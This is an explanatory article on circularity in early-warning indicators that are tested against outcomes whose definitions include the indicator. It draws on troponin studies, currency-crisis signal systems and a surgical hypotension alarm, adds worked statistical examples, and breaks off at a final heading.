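# Circularity in early-warning indicators defined from the outcome they predict

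## What it means for an early-warning indicator to be circular

An early-warning indicator is a quantity that people measure because they expect it to warn of something bad. Central banks watch credit growth for signs of a banking crisis, doctors watch blood tests, and AI developers run evaluations meant to detect whether a model is becoming dangerous. People test an indicator by comparing its past readings with a list of past events. The indicator is circular if the definition used to compile that list includes the indicator itself, something that moves with it, or a response to it. Part of the match between warnings and events is then true by definition, so the accuracy figures are less informative about the danger than they seem.

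Troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle into the blood, is a good first case. Delgado Benito, Ramos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested it as an early warning in *Comparison of Troponin in a Prehospital Blood Sample and Risk Scores*. Ambulance crews in Valladolid, Spain, drew blood from 333 adults with chest pain at first contact. A university laboratory measured the troponin afterwards, so no treating doctor saw the result. The researchers followed everyone for 30 days and counted deaths, heart attacks caused by a clot in a diseased coronary artery, and unplanned procedures to reopen or bypass an artery. Eighty-two patients had at least one of these, and troponin identified them better than three established clinical risk scores did.

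The hospital cardiologists decided which cases counted as heart attacks using the criteria of Thygesen, Alpert and colleagues in *Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2018)*. The criteria are a troponin level that rises or falls, with at least one value above the 99th percentile of a reference population, plus a further sign such as symptoms or a changed electrocardiogram. So troponin predicted a diagnosis that normally requires troponin. The hospitals took their own samples and ran them on other manufacturers' assays, but that does not remove the circularity. *Incorporation bias*, an entry on the emergency-medicine site First10EM, makes this point about troponin research in general.

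### The parts of a warning system

The indicator in Valladolid is the troponin concentration in the ambulance sample. The recorded event is the outcome under the dataset's written definition, here the 30-day composite of death, heart attack and unplanned procedure. The harm is the death of heart muscle and of patients, which is what people actually want to avoid.

The recorded event differs from the harm because the harm is hard to observe. Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026), in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, the current international standard, define infarction pathologically as the death of heart muscle cells from a lack of blood flow. Confirming that in tissue takes an autopsy, so in a living patient doctors have to rely on indirect evidence, of which troponin is the most convenient. Circular definitions often start this way, when nobody can observe a harm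 directly but a convenient measurement tends to accompany it.

The choice of measurement also changes the number of cases. *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* reports a trial of 48,282 patients, of whom 10,360 had a troponin level above the cut-off on a newer, more sensitive test. The older test would have missed 1,771 of them (17.1%). Not all of these patients had heart attacks, because troponin also rises in other heart and kidney conditions. But doctors ordinarily diagnose heart attacks from among patients with raised troponin, so changing the test enlarged that group even though the patients' hearts were the same.

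The horizon is the time between the warning and the event it is meant to predict. In this study it was nominally 30 days but often much shorter in practice. The crews drew blood a median of 35 minutes after symptoms began, and the cardiologists made their diagnoses during the same hospital stay, so many of the infarctions were presumably already under way when the blood was drawn. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) reserve the word "prognostic" for tests of outcomes that depend on the passage of time and further chance events. By that standard, a fair part of the Valladolid "prediction" is early diagnosis.

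The alarm threshold comes last, and is the indicator value at which someone issues a warning or acts. Delgado Benito and colleagues derived three thresholds, at 80, 780 and 1,120 nanograms per litre.

### Accuracy in one small table

Take the middle threshold and call any reading of 780 or more an alarm. The group sizes and percentages that Delgado Benito and colleagues report give these counts:

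| | Event within 30 days | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 68 | 30 | 98 |
| No alarm | 14 | 221 | 235 |
| Total | 82 | 251 | 333 |

Sensitivity is the share of events preceded by an alarm, here 68 of 82 (82.9%). Specificity is the share of non-events without an alarm, here 221 of 251 (88.0%). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms followed by an event, here 68 of 98 (69.4%). Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common events are. If only 5% of patients had an event, it would fall to about 27% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

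All three measures describe performance at a single threshold, whereas the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event case has a higher indicator score than a randomly chosen non-event case, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 82 patients with events and the 251 without form 20,582 such pairs. The reported AUROC of 0.916 means that the patient with the event had the higher troponin in roughly 18,850 of them.

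Suppose a perfect, independent standard produced the counts above, but the test result then influences how doubtful cases are classified. A reviewer sees high troponin in ten patients who had an alarm but no event, and decides that they had heart attacks after all. The same reviewer sees low troponin in five patients who had an event but no alarm, and gives them a different diagnosis.

| | Independent classification | After 15 changes |
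|---|---|---|
| Alarm, event | 68 | 78 |
| Alarm, no event | 30 | 20 |
| No alarm, event | 14 | 9 |
| No alarm, no event | 221 | 226 |
| Sensitivity | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Specificity | 88.0% | 91.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 69.4% | 79.6% |
| AUROC of the yes/no alarm | 0.855 | 0.908 |

The reviewer changed the labels of 4.5% of the patients. No one's blood or heart changed, and every measure went up. (The AUROC is lower here than 0.916 because a yes/no alarm throws away the differences within each group. For such an alarm it is simply the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

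Relabelling patients by the test's own result always raises both sensitivity and specificity. If *a* is the number of alarms with an event, *b* the number of alarms without one, *c* the number of events without an alarm and *d* the number of patients with neither, then sensitivity is *a*/(*a*+*c*) and specificity is *d*/(*b*+*d*). Moving *k* patients from *b* to *a* changes these to (*a*+*k*)/(*a*+*k*+*c*) and *d*/(*b*−*k*+*d*), while moving *m* patients from *c* to *d* changes them to *a*/(*a*+*c*−*m*) and (*d*+*m*)/(*b*+*d*+*m*). Both fractions grow in each case. Changing the threshold cannot raise both. In Valladolid, raising it from 80 to 1,120 nanograms increased specificity from 24.3% to 95.2% but lowered sensitivity from 100% to 74.4%.

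Incorporation bias usually makes a test look more accurate than it is, so it casts doubt on excellent results, but a biased study that finds poor accuracy can still be informative. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss research on using X-rays and CT scans to detect blocked brain shunts in children. The neurosurgeon's decision to operate served as proof of a blockage, and the surgeons had almost certainly looked at the scans before deciding. The scans performed poorly even with this advantage, so their real accuracy is probably worse.

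### When incorporation lowers the figures

Catalog of Bias, a reference site on research errors, warns that including a test in the standard used to judge it can make the test look less accurate than it is, as well as more accurate. The diagnosis of pancreatitis suggests how this can happen. In *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, Newman and Kohn (2020) describe a common definition of the disease that requires at least two of three features, one of which is a high blood level of the enzyme amylase or lipase. Studies of these enzyme tests have used that definition to determine which patients had the disease.

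Suppose a test is perfect, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Each of the other two features is a poor guide, appearing independently in 60% of the sick and 20% of the well. Under the two-of-three rule, 84 of the sick patients count as cases, and so do 36 healthy patients who have both poor features. The test is positive in 84 of these 120 recorded cases. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 70% and its measured specificity is 98.2%, although both are truly 100%.

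Incorporation still raised the test's measured accuracy here. Removing the test from the definition and requiring both poor features instead lowers its measured sensitivity to 50% and its specificity to 93.1%. The errors of the other components pull the measured values below the true ones, in line with the finding of Kohn and colleagues that a faulty standard lowers both measures when its mistakes are independent of the test's. Incorporation can therefore safely be expected to raise measured accuracy above what an independent standard of similar quality would give, but the result can still be lower than the test's true accuracy.

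The Catalog of Bias entry also reports that odds ratios were 60% higher on average in studies that used two or more reference standards than in studies that used one. Using several standards is a related but separate fault, so this figure does not measure the effect of incorporation.

### How much of the troponin result is circular?

The published numbers don't show how much of the ambulance troponin test's accuracy comes from circularity. Delgado Benito and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give two reasons for thinking it limited. First, the three rival risk scores also included the ambulance troponin, so they benefited too, though the researchers concede that the continuous measurement may have gained more. Second, the first hospital troponin, which did feed into the diagnosis, had an AUROC of only 0.821, which would be odd if circularity alone explained the ambulance test's 0.916.

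The second reason rules out the most extreme reading, but it doesn't limit how large the inflation could be. The diagnosis requires a rise or fall across more than one sample, so the first hospital value is only part of what defines the event. The 0.821 also comes from two hospitals that used different manufacturers' assays, and mixing their scales may by itself make the ranking of patients less accurate.

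HEART, one of the three risk scores, combines troponin with history, electrocardiogram, age and risk factors. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a meta-analysis protocol, flags the same overlap between the score and its usual outcome. In Valladolid, HEART reached an AUROC of 0.721 with its troponin component at the manufacturer's cut-off and 0.638 with the component removed. We can't tell how much of this drop is due to circularity, because removing troponin took away its real information about the heart as well as the advantage it had from being part of the outcome's definition.

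Death would be a non-circular outcome, since it can be established without a troponin result. There were 12 deaths, too few to support firm conclusions. One of the patients who died had a torn aorta and an ambulance troponin in the low range.

### Endogenous event definitions and their other names

A definition of the recorded event is endogenous if it includes the indicator, a closely related measure, or a response to the indicator. (Economists use "endogenous" for something determined inside the system under study.) Circularity is the part of the dependence between the indicator and the recorded event that exists because of this definition.

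An indicator is therefore circular only in relation to a particular definition of the outcome. According to *The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction*, a commentary on the new criteria, the 2026 definition is the first to give clinics without blood markers or imaging a way to diagnose infarction. If such a clinic made its diagnoses without blood tests but sent samples elsewhere for research, the same troponin test could be compared with diagnoses that didn't depend on troponin. Avoiding circularity this way would probably mean using a less accurate standard.

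Several fields discovered and named this fault separately. Medical researchers call it incorporation bias, because the standard used to judge a test incorporates the test. Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test's efficacy may look falsely high unless doctors interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently. They thought this precaution and a broader choice of patients might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment over two tests, including the carcinoembryonic antigen test. A test can be incorporated even without a written rule that makes it part of the diagnosis. Kohn and colleagues describe a heart-failure study in which two cardiologists decided who had the disease after reading charts that included the chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of their diagnosis.

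Psychologists use the term criterion contamination for a broader problem than circularity. The criterion is the measure of success against which they validate a test, such as a supervisor's rating of a new employee. In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that their colleagues insisted on validating tests but gave little systematic thought to the criteria. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, adapts their scheme and defines contamination as the introduction of extraneous elements into the criterion. A supervisor's fondness for tall employees contaminates the rating, but the rating becomes circular if the supervisor has seen the test scores and rates accordingly. The same scheme lists criterion deficiency, the omission of something pertinent, which is one way a recorded event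 can miss the harm without being circular.

The closest term in machine learning is label leakage. The label is the outcome a model learns to predict, and it leaks when the input data contain traces of it that would not be available in real use. A typical example is a model that "predicts" heart attacks from records that include a prescription written after the diagnosis. The term comes from work on stored datasets, where information from before and after the event sits in the same row. Leakage and incorporation both inflate measured accuracy, but leakage usually carries information from the outcome into the indicator, while incorporation carries it the other way.

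### Persistence, overfitting and targeting

A forecaster can validly use today's river gauge reading to predict whether tomorrow's will pass the flood mark, even though both readings measure the same variable. A river that is high today is more likely to flood tomorrow because water takes time to drain, and no definition forces the two readings to be similar. But if "flood" means an average above the mark over a week that includes today, part of the link is arithmetic, because today's reading counts toward the average. Troponin shows both kinds of link. Its level stays raised for days after an injury, so samples taken in the ambulance and at the hospital agree partly because the same damaged muscle released the troponin in both.

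Real persistence raises the separate question of whether an indicator adds anything. The usual check is to compare it with a persistence baseline, which is a forecast that uses only the current value of a variable in the event definition, such as today's gauge reading. A flood model that predicts no better than this baseline may be valid and still give no extra warning.

The Valladolid study also has some overfitting, which is a mismatch between a rule and new data. The researchers picked 80 nanograms because no patient below it had an event, then reported 100% sensitivity in the same patients. They call the threshold exploratory and put the lower confidence limit at 95.6%. Testing it in new patients would reveal overfitting but not circularity, because the new cardiologists would also use troponin to diagnose events, so the inflated figure would recur.

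Circularity differs from Goodhart's law, which describes how an indicator becomes less reliable when people aim at it. If a health ministry rewards hospitals for short waiting times, staff may find ways to stop the clock early, and waiting times no longer track the quality of care as they once did. Circularity is present before anyone acts on the indicator, and it keeps the measured accuracy high. The two problems together are worse than either alone. When the definition of the recorded event includes the indicator, people who push the indicator down also reduce the number of recorded events, so the measured accuracy can stay high while the harm continues.

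### Four routes into circularity

- Shared component: the event definition includes the indicator or a close relative, as with troponin and infarction.
- Case selection: the indicator influences which cases anyone examines, and so which ones can enter the list of events.
- Response in the definition: an event counts once somebody reacts to the danger, as when a surgeon's decision to operate stands for a blocked shunt, and the indicator helps to trigger the reaction.
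- Outcome in the indicator: knowledge of the outcome shapes the reading. Worster and Carpenter note that doctors are much more likely to find signs of a starved heart on an electrocardiogram after learning that the troponin is high.

A study can be circular in more than one way. Delgado Benito and colleagues screened 176 patients for a possible heart attack because they had a coronary diagnosis, a raised hospital troponin, a coronary procedure or a death on record. They classified the other 157, who all had hospital troponin below the cut-off, as non-cases without further review. The study would therefore have missed any heart attack that the hospital had missed in this group.

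## When the indicator is one component of the event

Troponin is one item on a diagnostic checklist. In economics, the same fault often appears in a numerical index, where it is easier to analyze mathematically. Researchers add several measurements together to form the index, record an event whenever it passes a cut-off, and then look for early warnings among the same measurements. Systems for predicting currency crises work this way, and economists have tested them repeatedly since the 1990s.

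### A worked example

This example is invented and uses no data. Let X be the indicator and Z another monthly quantity. Both have a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and neither carries any information about the other, now or later. The event index is

I = (X + Z)/√2

Dividing by √2 gives the index a variance of one as well. X persists from month to month with an autocorrelation of φ, so its value now and its value *h* months later correlate at φ^h. The correlation between the indicator now and the index *h* months later is then

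corr(X now, I later) = [corr(X now, X later) + corr(X now, Z later)]/√2 = φ^h/√2

In the brackets, corr(X now, X later) measures only how well X predicts itself. The indicator can warn about the rest of the index only through corr(X now, Z later), which is zero here. Even so, with φ = 0.9, the indicator's correlation with the index is 0.64 one month later and 0.20 twelve months later.

An event is a month in which I exceeds 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. If X is now 2, then next month X has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19, so X + Z has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 1.19. An event requires X + Z to exceed 1.645 × √2, or about 2.33, and the chance of that is about 31%, six times the base rate.

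| Months ahead | Correlation of X with the index | Chance of an event if X is 2 now | AUROC of X for the event | AUROC of X for a harm that depends on Z alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 31% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 17% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.06 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

This is a sound forecast of the index, just as today's river level is a sound guide to tomorrow's. But the last column shows that X is useless as a warning of harm if the harm depends on Z alone. Someone who tested X only against the list of events would see an AUROC of 0.86 and have no reason to suspect this.

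The same arithmetic applies when psychologists check whether a question belongs in a questionnaire, and they call it part-whole correlation. Each answer counts toward the total score, so it correlates with the total even if it is unrelated to the other answers. For ten unrelated questions of equal variance, the correlation is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Psychologists usually correct for this by leaving the question out of the total before calculating the correlation.

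### When the event is a change

Many event definitions use the change in a variable, while the indicator is its level. The overlap then reverses the sign. Take X as before, and let the event depend on how far X moves over the next *h* months. The covariance between X now and that change is φ^h − 1, and the variance of the change is 2(1 − φ^h), so the correlation is

corr(X now, X later − X now) = −√((1 − φ^h)/2)

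With φ = 0.9, this correlation is −0.22 at one month and −0.60 at twelve. A high value tends to fall, and a longer horizon includes more of the fall. The correlation in the table above weakens with time, but this one strengthens toward −0.71, its value when the two readings are unrelated.

The medical statistician P. D. Oldham warned of this problem in 1962. If doctors measure blood pressure before and after a useless treatment, the patients with the highest first readings will on average show the largest falls, so the treatment will seem to work best in the most severe cases. Oldham proposed comparing the change with the average of the two readings, which removes the artefact if both readings are equally variable. In 1981 the surgeon Joseph Archie used the term "mathematical coupling" for the wider problem of analysing two variables as if they were separate measurements when one contains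 all or part of the other.

Coupling makes an indicator look better than it is if the alarm goes off at high values and the event is a large fall. If the alarm goes off at low values and the event is a further fall, coupling makes the indicator look worse, because low values tend to recover.

### The exchange market pressure index

*Currency Crises* (Glick and Hutchison, 2011) defines a currency crisis as a speculative attack that either causes a sharp depreciation or forces the authorities to defend the currency by selling foreign reserves and raising interest rates. A list of depreciations alone would miss the attacks that a central bank defeated. Economists therefore combine the signs of an attack into an exchange market pressure index, which rises when the currency loses value, reserves fall or, in some versions, interest rates go up.

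The best-known warning system built on such an index is the signals approach of Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, reproduced it in detail at the International Monetary Fund. The index for each month is

pressure = percentage depreciation + *w* × percentage fall in reserves

where the weight *w* gives the two terms equal variance. A crisis is a month in which the index exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations. Other researchers vary the recipe. Wang and Zong (2020), in *Are Crises Predictable?*, set out an earlier index by Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz that has an interest-rate term and replaces reserves with the ratio of reserves to narrow money, measured relative to the United States.

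The two-part index closely matches the invented one because its components have equal variance. If depreciation and reserve losses were independent, each would have a same-month correlation of 0.71 with the index, or 0.58 if the index had a third independent component of equal variance. A country could also have a recorded crisis without any change in its exchange rate. With two independent components, this would require reserves to fall by about 4.2 of their own standard deviations.

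The probabilities in the table assume a normal distribution, so they do not apply to real currencies. Under that distribution, a three-standard-deviation month occurs about once every 740 months, which would give roughly eight crises for 20 countries over 25 years. The list for the original study has 76. The correlation formulas still apply because they don't depend on the shape of the distribution.

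### The indicators that share a component

Reinhart and colleagues tested 15 monthly indicators. Each one issues a signal when it crosses a threshold, and the signal counts as good if a crisis follows within 24 months. They score each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one, or (1 − specificity)/sensitivity in the terms used earlier. They set each threshold where this ratio is lowest. A ratio of 1 means that signals are equally common in calm and pre-crisis months, and a ratio of 0.2 means that they are five times as common in pre-crisis months.

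Four of the 15 indicators contain something that is also in the index. International reserves are in the index directly, and they are also the denominator of the ratio of M2 (a broad measure of the money supply) to reserves. The third indicator is how far the real exchange rate, which is the ordinary exchange rate adjusted for prices at home and abroad, has risen above its trend. The fourth is stock prices, which the researchers measured in dollars, so a depreciation lowers them automatically.

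The table compares these four indicators with four others that share no component with the index. Berg and Pattillo reprint the original scores beside those from their own rerun on the same 20 countries, and also report scores for a different set of 23 emerging economies.

| Indicator | Shared with the index | Original ratio | Rerun, same countries | 23 emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, distance from trend | Exchange rate | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
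| M2/reserves, growth | Reserves | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Reserves, growth | Reserves | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Stock prices in dollars, growth | Exchange rate | 0.47 | 1.81 | 1.59 |
| Exports, growth | Nothing | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Industrial production, growth | Nothing | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Excess M1 (narrow money beyond estimated demand) | Nothing | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Domestic credit/GDP, growth | Nothing | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

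In the original estimates, a signal from the real exchange rate raised the probability of a crisis within two years by 39 percentage points, and a signal from reserves raised it by 16. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky 1997), the working-paper version of the study, lists the five indicators with the best record: exports, the real exchange rate, M2/reserves, output and stock prices. Three of the five share a component with the index.

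The three indicators built on reserves or the real exchange rate barely changed in the rerun, while industrial production went from useful to worse than useless. We would expect this if part of the three indicators' success came from the crisis definition, which doesn't change with the sample. But the pattern is suggestive at best, because exports also held up fairly well without any overlap, and the stock price indicator did far worse despite its overlap. Berg and Pattillo suspect that small revisions to the underlying data explain some of the differences.

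### What the overlap can explain over two years

For reserves, the overlap probably explains little of the indicator's performance. The indicator is the change in reserves over the past year, and the index uses the change in a single month. When the crisis comes after the signal, no month counts in both. The overlap can then matter only if a month of losses makes another month of losses more likely. If monthly changes had an autocorrelation of 0.3, the past year's change would correlate with next month's index at only about 0.07 through the shared component, and at practically zero with the index a year ahead. Unless reserve losses are much more persistent than this, the overlap could hardly produce a ratio of 0.55 by itself.

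The real exchange rate needs a separate calculation because the indicator is a level and the index contains a change. An overvalued currency must lose value in real terms to return to its trend, and nominal depreciation is one way to do so. With φ = 0.9, the level has a correlation of −0.22 with its own change over the next month, but only −0.07 with its change in the single month that ends a year from now. Its correlation with the total change over 24 months is −0.68. Overvaluation will therefore reliably "predict" depreciation at long horizons in any country whose real exchange rate returns to trend.

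A return to trend doesn't require a crash, however. Prices can adjust slowly while the currency drifts down, without any month coming near three standard deviations. Mean reversion can explain the direction of the movement over two years, but not the suddenness that the index records as a crisis.

A 24-month window makes it hard to separate these effects in the published scores. A signal one month before a crisis counts the same as one 23 months before, although the overlap between indicator and event is far more likely to have produced the later signal. Wang and Zong criticize such windows because they don't measure lead time. Scoring signals separately at, for example, 1 to 3 months and 12 to 24 months would show how much of the accuracy remains once persistence has faded.

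Berg and Pattillo also asked how the system would have done before the Asian crisis of 1997. They combined the eight indicators that had been informative in their own data, three of which share a component with the index, and issued an alarm when the estimated probability of a crisis passed 25%. The alarms covered 31 of the 122 monthly observations that preceded a crisis. They were statistically better than guessing, but a crisis followed only 37% of them, compared with 24% of the months without an alarm.

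Testing the system on new years of data doesn't remove the overlap, because the same index defines the crises in those years. But the system missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months even with whatever help the definition gave it, so the poor result is informative, as it was for the brain-shunt scans.

### The case for keeping reserves in both places

Economists have a good reason to watch reserves regardless of how anyone defines a crisis. A government that fixes its exchange rate has to sell foreign currency at that rate to anyone who wants it, and once its reserves run out it has to let its own currency fall. In early models of currency crises, speculators foresee this and attack the currency before the reserves are gone. After Mexico's 1994 crisis, Sachs, Tornell and Velasco argued that investors flee countries whose reserves are small relative to the money that could leave, because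 those countries can't absorb the outflow. On either account, low reserves help cause the crash.

If so, reserves should also predict crises under a definition that leaves them out. In the terms of the worked example, this tests whether X helps predict Z. Frankel and Rose use such a definition, counting a currency crash when the exchange rate depreciates by at least 25% in a year and the depreciation exceeds the previous year's by at least ten percentage points. *Effectiveness of Early Warning Models* (Padhan and Prabheesh, 2019) describes a variant by Milesi-Ferretti and Razin that also excludes reserves.

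Berg and Pattillo estimated the Frankel and Rose model on more than 100 developing countries from 1970 to 1996. Countries with more reserves relative to imports were less likely to have a crash, and the estimate was 3.9 times its standard error (researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as statistically significant). In a narrower group of 41 larger and richer countries, this ratio was no longer significant, but the ratio of reserves to M2 was, with an estimate 3.5 times its standard error. When that ratio was ten percentage points higher, the probability of a crash was about two points lower. Frankel and Rose emphasized low reserves in the conclusion of their original study, but Berg and Pattillo point out that the effect was significant in fewer than half of that study's specifications.

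This is fairly good evidence that reserves carry real information about depreciation. Including reserve losses in a pressure index can bias the result in either direction. Low reserves tend to recover, so they should be followed by fewer large losses, and the index would then understate the danger. But a given sale is also a larger percentage loss when reserves are low, which would make the index overstate the danger. Selling $1 billion is a 5% loss for a country that holds $20 billion and a 25% loss if it holds $4 billion. Defining the event by depreciation alone avoids both problems.

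Defining the event by depreciation alone does not remove the circularity for the real exchange rate. Overvaluation was a significant predictor in the 1970–96 estimates, with a coefficient 3.3 times its standard error, but Berg and Pattillo measured it as the distance from the country's average exchange rate over the full period, including the years after the crash. A crash lowers that average, so the years before it look more overvalued than they would have with the data available at the time. To test overvaluation fairly, researchers would need to measure it against a trend that uses only past data and predict an outcome that does not include the exchange rate, such as lost output.

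### What happens when the definition changes

A depreciation-only list leaves out every attack that the authorities defeated. Frankel and Rose accepted this omission because reserve figures are a noisy measure of intervention and many governments controlled interest rates. Their use of annual data also means that none of the Asian countries had a crisis in 1997 under this definition, because the currencies fell late in the year. The pressure index identifies crises in Thailand, Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia. Berg and Pattillo therefore could not calculate a hit rate for the Frankel and Rose model in 1997 and had to compare its predictions with the size of each depreciation. The model explained 11% of the variation in countries' rankings, which was not statistically significant, while the signals approach explained 28% of the variation in rankings by its own index.

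We can't attribute the gap between 11% and 28% to the overlap alone, because the two models differ in their indicators, countries and data frequency as well as their outcomes. A cleaner experiment would score the same indicators against both lists.

The same definition can produce different lists of crises. When Berg and Pattillo applied Reinhart and colleagues' definition to the same countries, they failed to match 14 of the 76 original crises. Data revisions can move a month from just above the cut-off to just below it.

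Some economists were dissatisfied with cut-offs and stopped dating crises in advance. *Early warning systems for currency crises*, a dissertation, argues that crisis dates depend on arbitrary thresholds and that reducing an index to yes or no throws information away. It instead proposes a Markov-switching model, which assumes that the economy is always in one of two unobserved states, calm or crisis. Exchange rates behave differently in each state, and the chance of moving from one to the other varies over time. The model uses the currency's movements to estimate the probability that each month belonged to the crisis state.

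Abiad (2003), in *Early Warning Systems*, applied this method to the Asian crisis countries with data from 1972 to 1999, estimating a separate model for each country. He reports that the method signalled crises better than standard systems and gave fewer false alarms, and that different indicators mattered in different countries. *Markov Chains In Predictive Models Of Currency Crises* reports moderate success with the same kind of model for Southeast Asia.

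Abiad says the model identifies crises "endogenously", meaning as part of the estimation. This removes the arbitrary cut-off on the index, but it can bring the indicator back into the definition of the event. If the chance of entering the crisis state depends on the indicators, so does the estimated probability that a given month was a crisis.

Suppose the currencies of two countries fall by the same amount, and a fall of that size is three times as likely in the crisis state as in the calm state. If the chance of a crisis that month based on the indicators was 5% in the first country and 30% in the second, Bayes' rule raises it to 14% in the first, or 0.15/(0.15 + 0.95), and 56% in the second, or 0.90/(0.90 + 0.70). Researchers conventionally count a month as a crisis when the probability is above one half, so they would count a crisis only in the second country, and the indicators would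 appear to have been right in both. The effect is largest for ambiguous months. A collapse that is 1,000 times as likely in the crisis state would count as a crisis in either country.

A researcher can avoid this circularity by using a model to date crises from market movements alone before testing the indicators. Wang and Zong compared ways of dating crises in China's currency and stock markets, including a switching model that sorts periods by market volatility. They found that this model, with a cut-off that adapts to the data, classified crisis periods most accurately and greatly improved the precision of the forecasts. Precision may have improved because the new dates track real crises more closely, or because they are easier to predict, since volatile periods tend to last and current volatility is a good guide to the next month's.

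Wang and Zong's prediction target for long-horizon forecasts also overlaps with some indicators, whatever model is used. They count a month as correctly warned if a crisis occurs at any point from that month to twelve months later. When the crisis occurs in that same month, any indicator that measures change over the past year includes the crisis month. Even if monthly changes in reserves were completely unpredictable, the past year's change would have a correlation of about 0.20 with the current month's two-part pressure index. Starting the window one month later would reduce that correlation to zero.

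## When the indicator decides which cases count as events

Circularity is harder to spot when it comes from the choice of cases than when the indicator is part of an event index, where the formula shows the overlap. If researchers use the indicator's reading to help decide which cases count as events or non-events, that choice creates some of the difference in the indicator between the two groups.

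This happened with the Hypotension Prediction Index, an alarm that the medical device company Edwards Lifesciences developed for use during surgery. Anaesthetists monitor mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Patients whose pressure falls too low during an operation are more likely to die or to have a kidney injury or heart attack afterwards. The index is a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. It is meant to give up to 15 minutes' warning of hypotension, defined here as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. By default, the alarm goes off when the index rises above 85.

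Hatib and colleagues developed the index and described it in 2018. They screened 3,022 features of the pressure wave and about 2.6 million combinations of them, then used 23 in a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The company kept the details secret.

### How the developers chose their cases

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, quote the sampling rule from the original study. The developers counted as an event any stretch of at least a minute with every reading below 65. They then took the sample recorded 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was at that point.

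For non-events, the developers instead looked for continuous 30-minute stretches, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension, in which every reading was above 75, and took the sample at the midpoint. Since the midpoint reading also had to be above 75, any sample below 75 had to come from an event. The developers were also not testing a forecast for non-events, because each sample came from the middle of the stable period it was supposed to predict.

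*The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose pressure is 70 now and 80 fifteen minutes later. An alarm at the first reading would have been false, but the developers' rule excluded such patients from the data used both to train the index and to test it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 pressure readings come before an event. Those 100 average 75 mmHg, and the other 900 average 85. Both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm goes off at any reading below 75.

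The middle column of the table excludes non-events with a current reading below 75, as the developers' rule did. The last column instead excludes non-events in which the pressure later ended up between 65 and 75. For that column, suppose that 300 of the 900 non-events ended up in this range. Their current readings average 79 and those of the other 600 average 88, both with a standard deviation of 9. Combined, the two groups' readings closely match those of the original 900.

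| | All cases | Non-events now below 75 removed | Non-events later at 65–75 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-events kept | 900 | 757 | 600 |
| False alarms | 143 | 0 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Specificity | 84% | 100% | 93% |
| Positive predictive value | 26% | 100% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The same alarm catches the same 50 events in every column. Excluding the low non-events removes all 143 false alarms, so specificity and positive predictive value rise to 100% by construction. AUROC rises less because half of the events have current readings above 75, where they still overlap with the remaining non-events.

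The selection also affects what a model learns. With all cases included, a reading of 70 has a 23% chance of leading to an event. Removing the low non-events raises that chance to 100%, while the chance just above 75 is still only about 15%. The data therefore show a sudden jump in risk below 75 that doesn't exist in patients. Training on these data favors relying on current pressure, because below 75 no other feature of the wave can improve a classification that is already perfect.

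### Leaving out intermediate outcomes

The last column of the table shows the effect of the developers' "grey zone". They counted pressure below 65 as hypotension and pressure above 75 as its absence, and left out everything between. In the example, this removes about 99 of the 143 false alarms, because patients whose pressure ends up slightly above the cut-off often had low readings beforehand. Leaving out borderline cases makes most tests look better, even if nobody selects cases by their test result.

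Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues (2025) accept in *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* that a grey zone is sensible, because a pressure slightly above 65 may still be too low for some patients' organs. The original study also suggested that false alarms in this range might be beneficial. But in an operating room the alarm also goes off for patients in this range, and someone has to decide whether to treat them. An accuracy figure that omits these patients overstates how often the alarm correctly predicts the event.

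A researcher can use a grey zone for outcomes without restricting the readings that come before them. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest an optional extra analysis that requires non-events to have a later pressure above 75 but accepts any pressure at the time of the prediction. The patient who went from 70 to 80 would then count as a false alarm.

### The critique of the published accuracy

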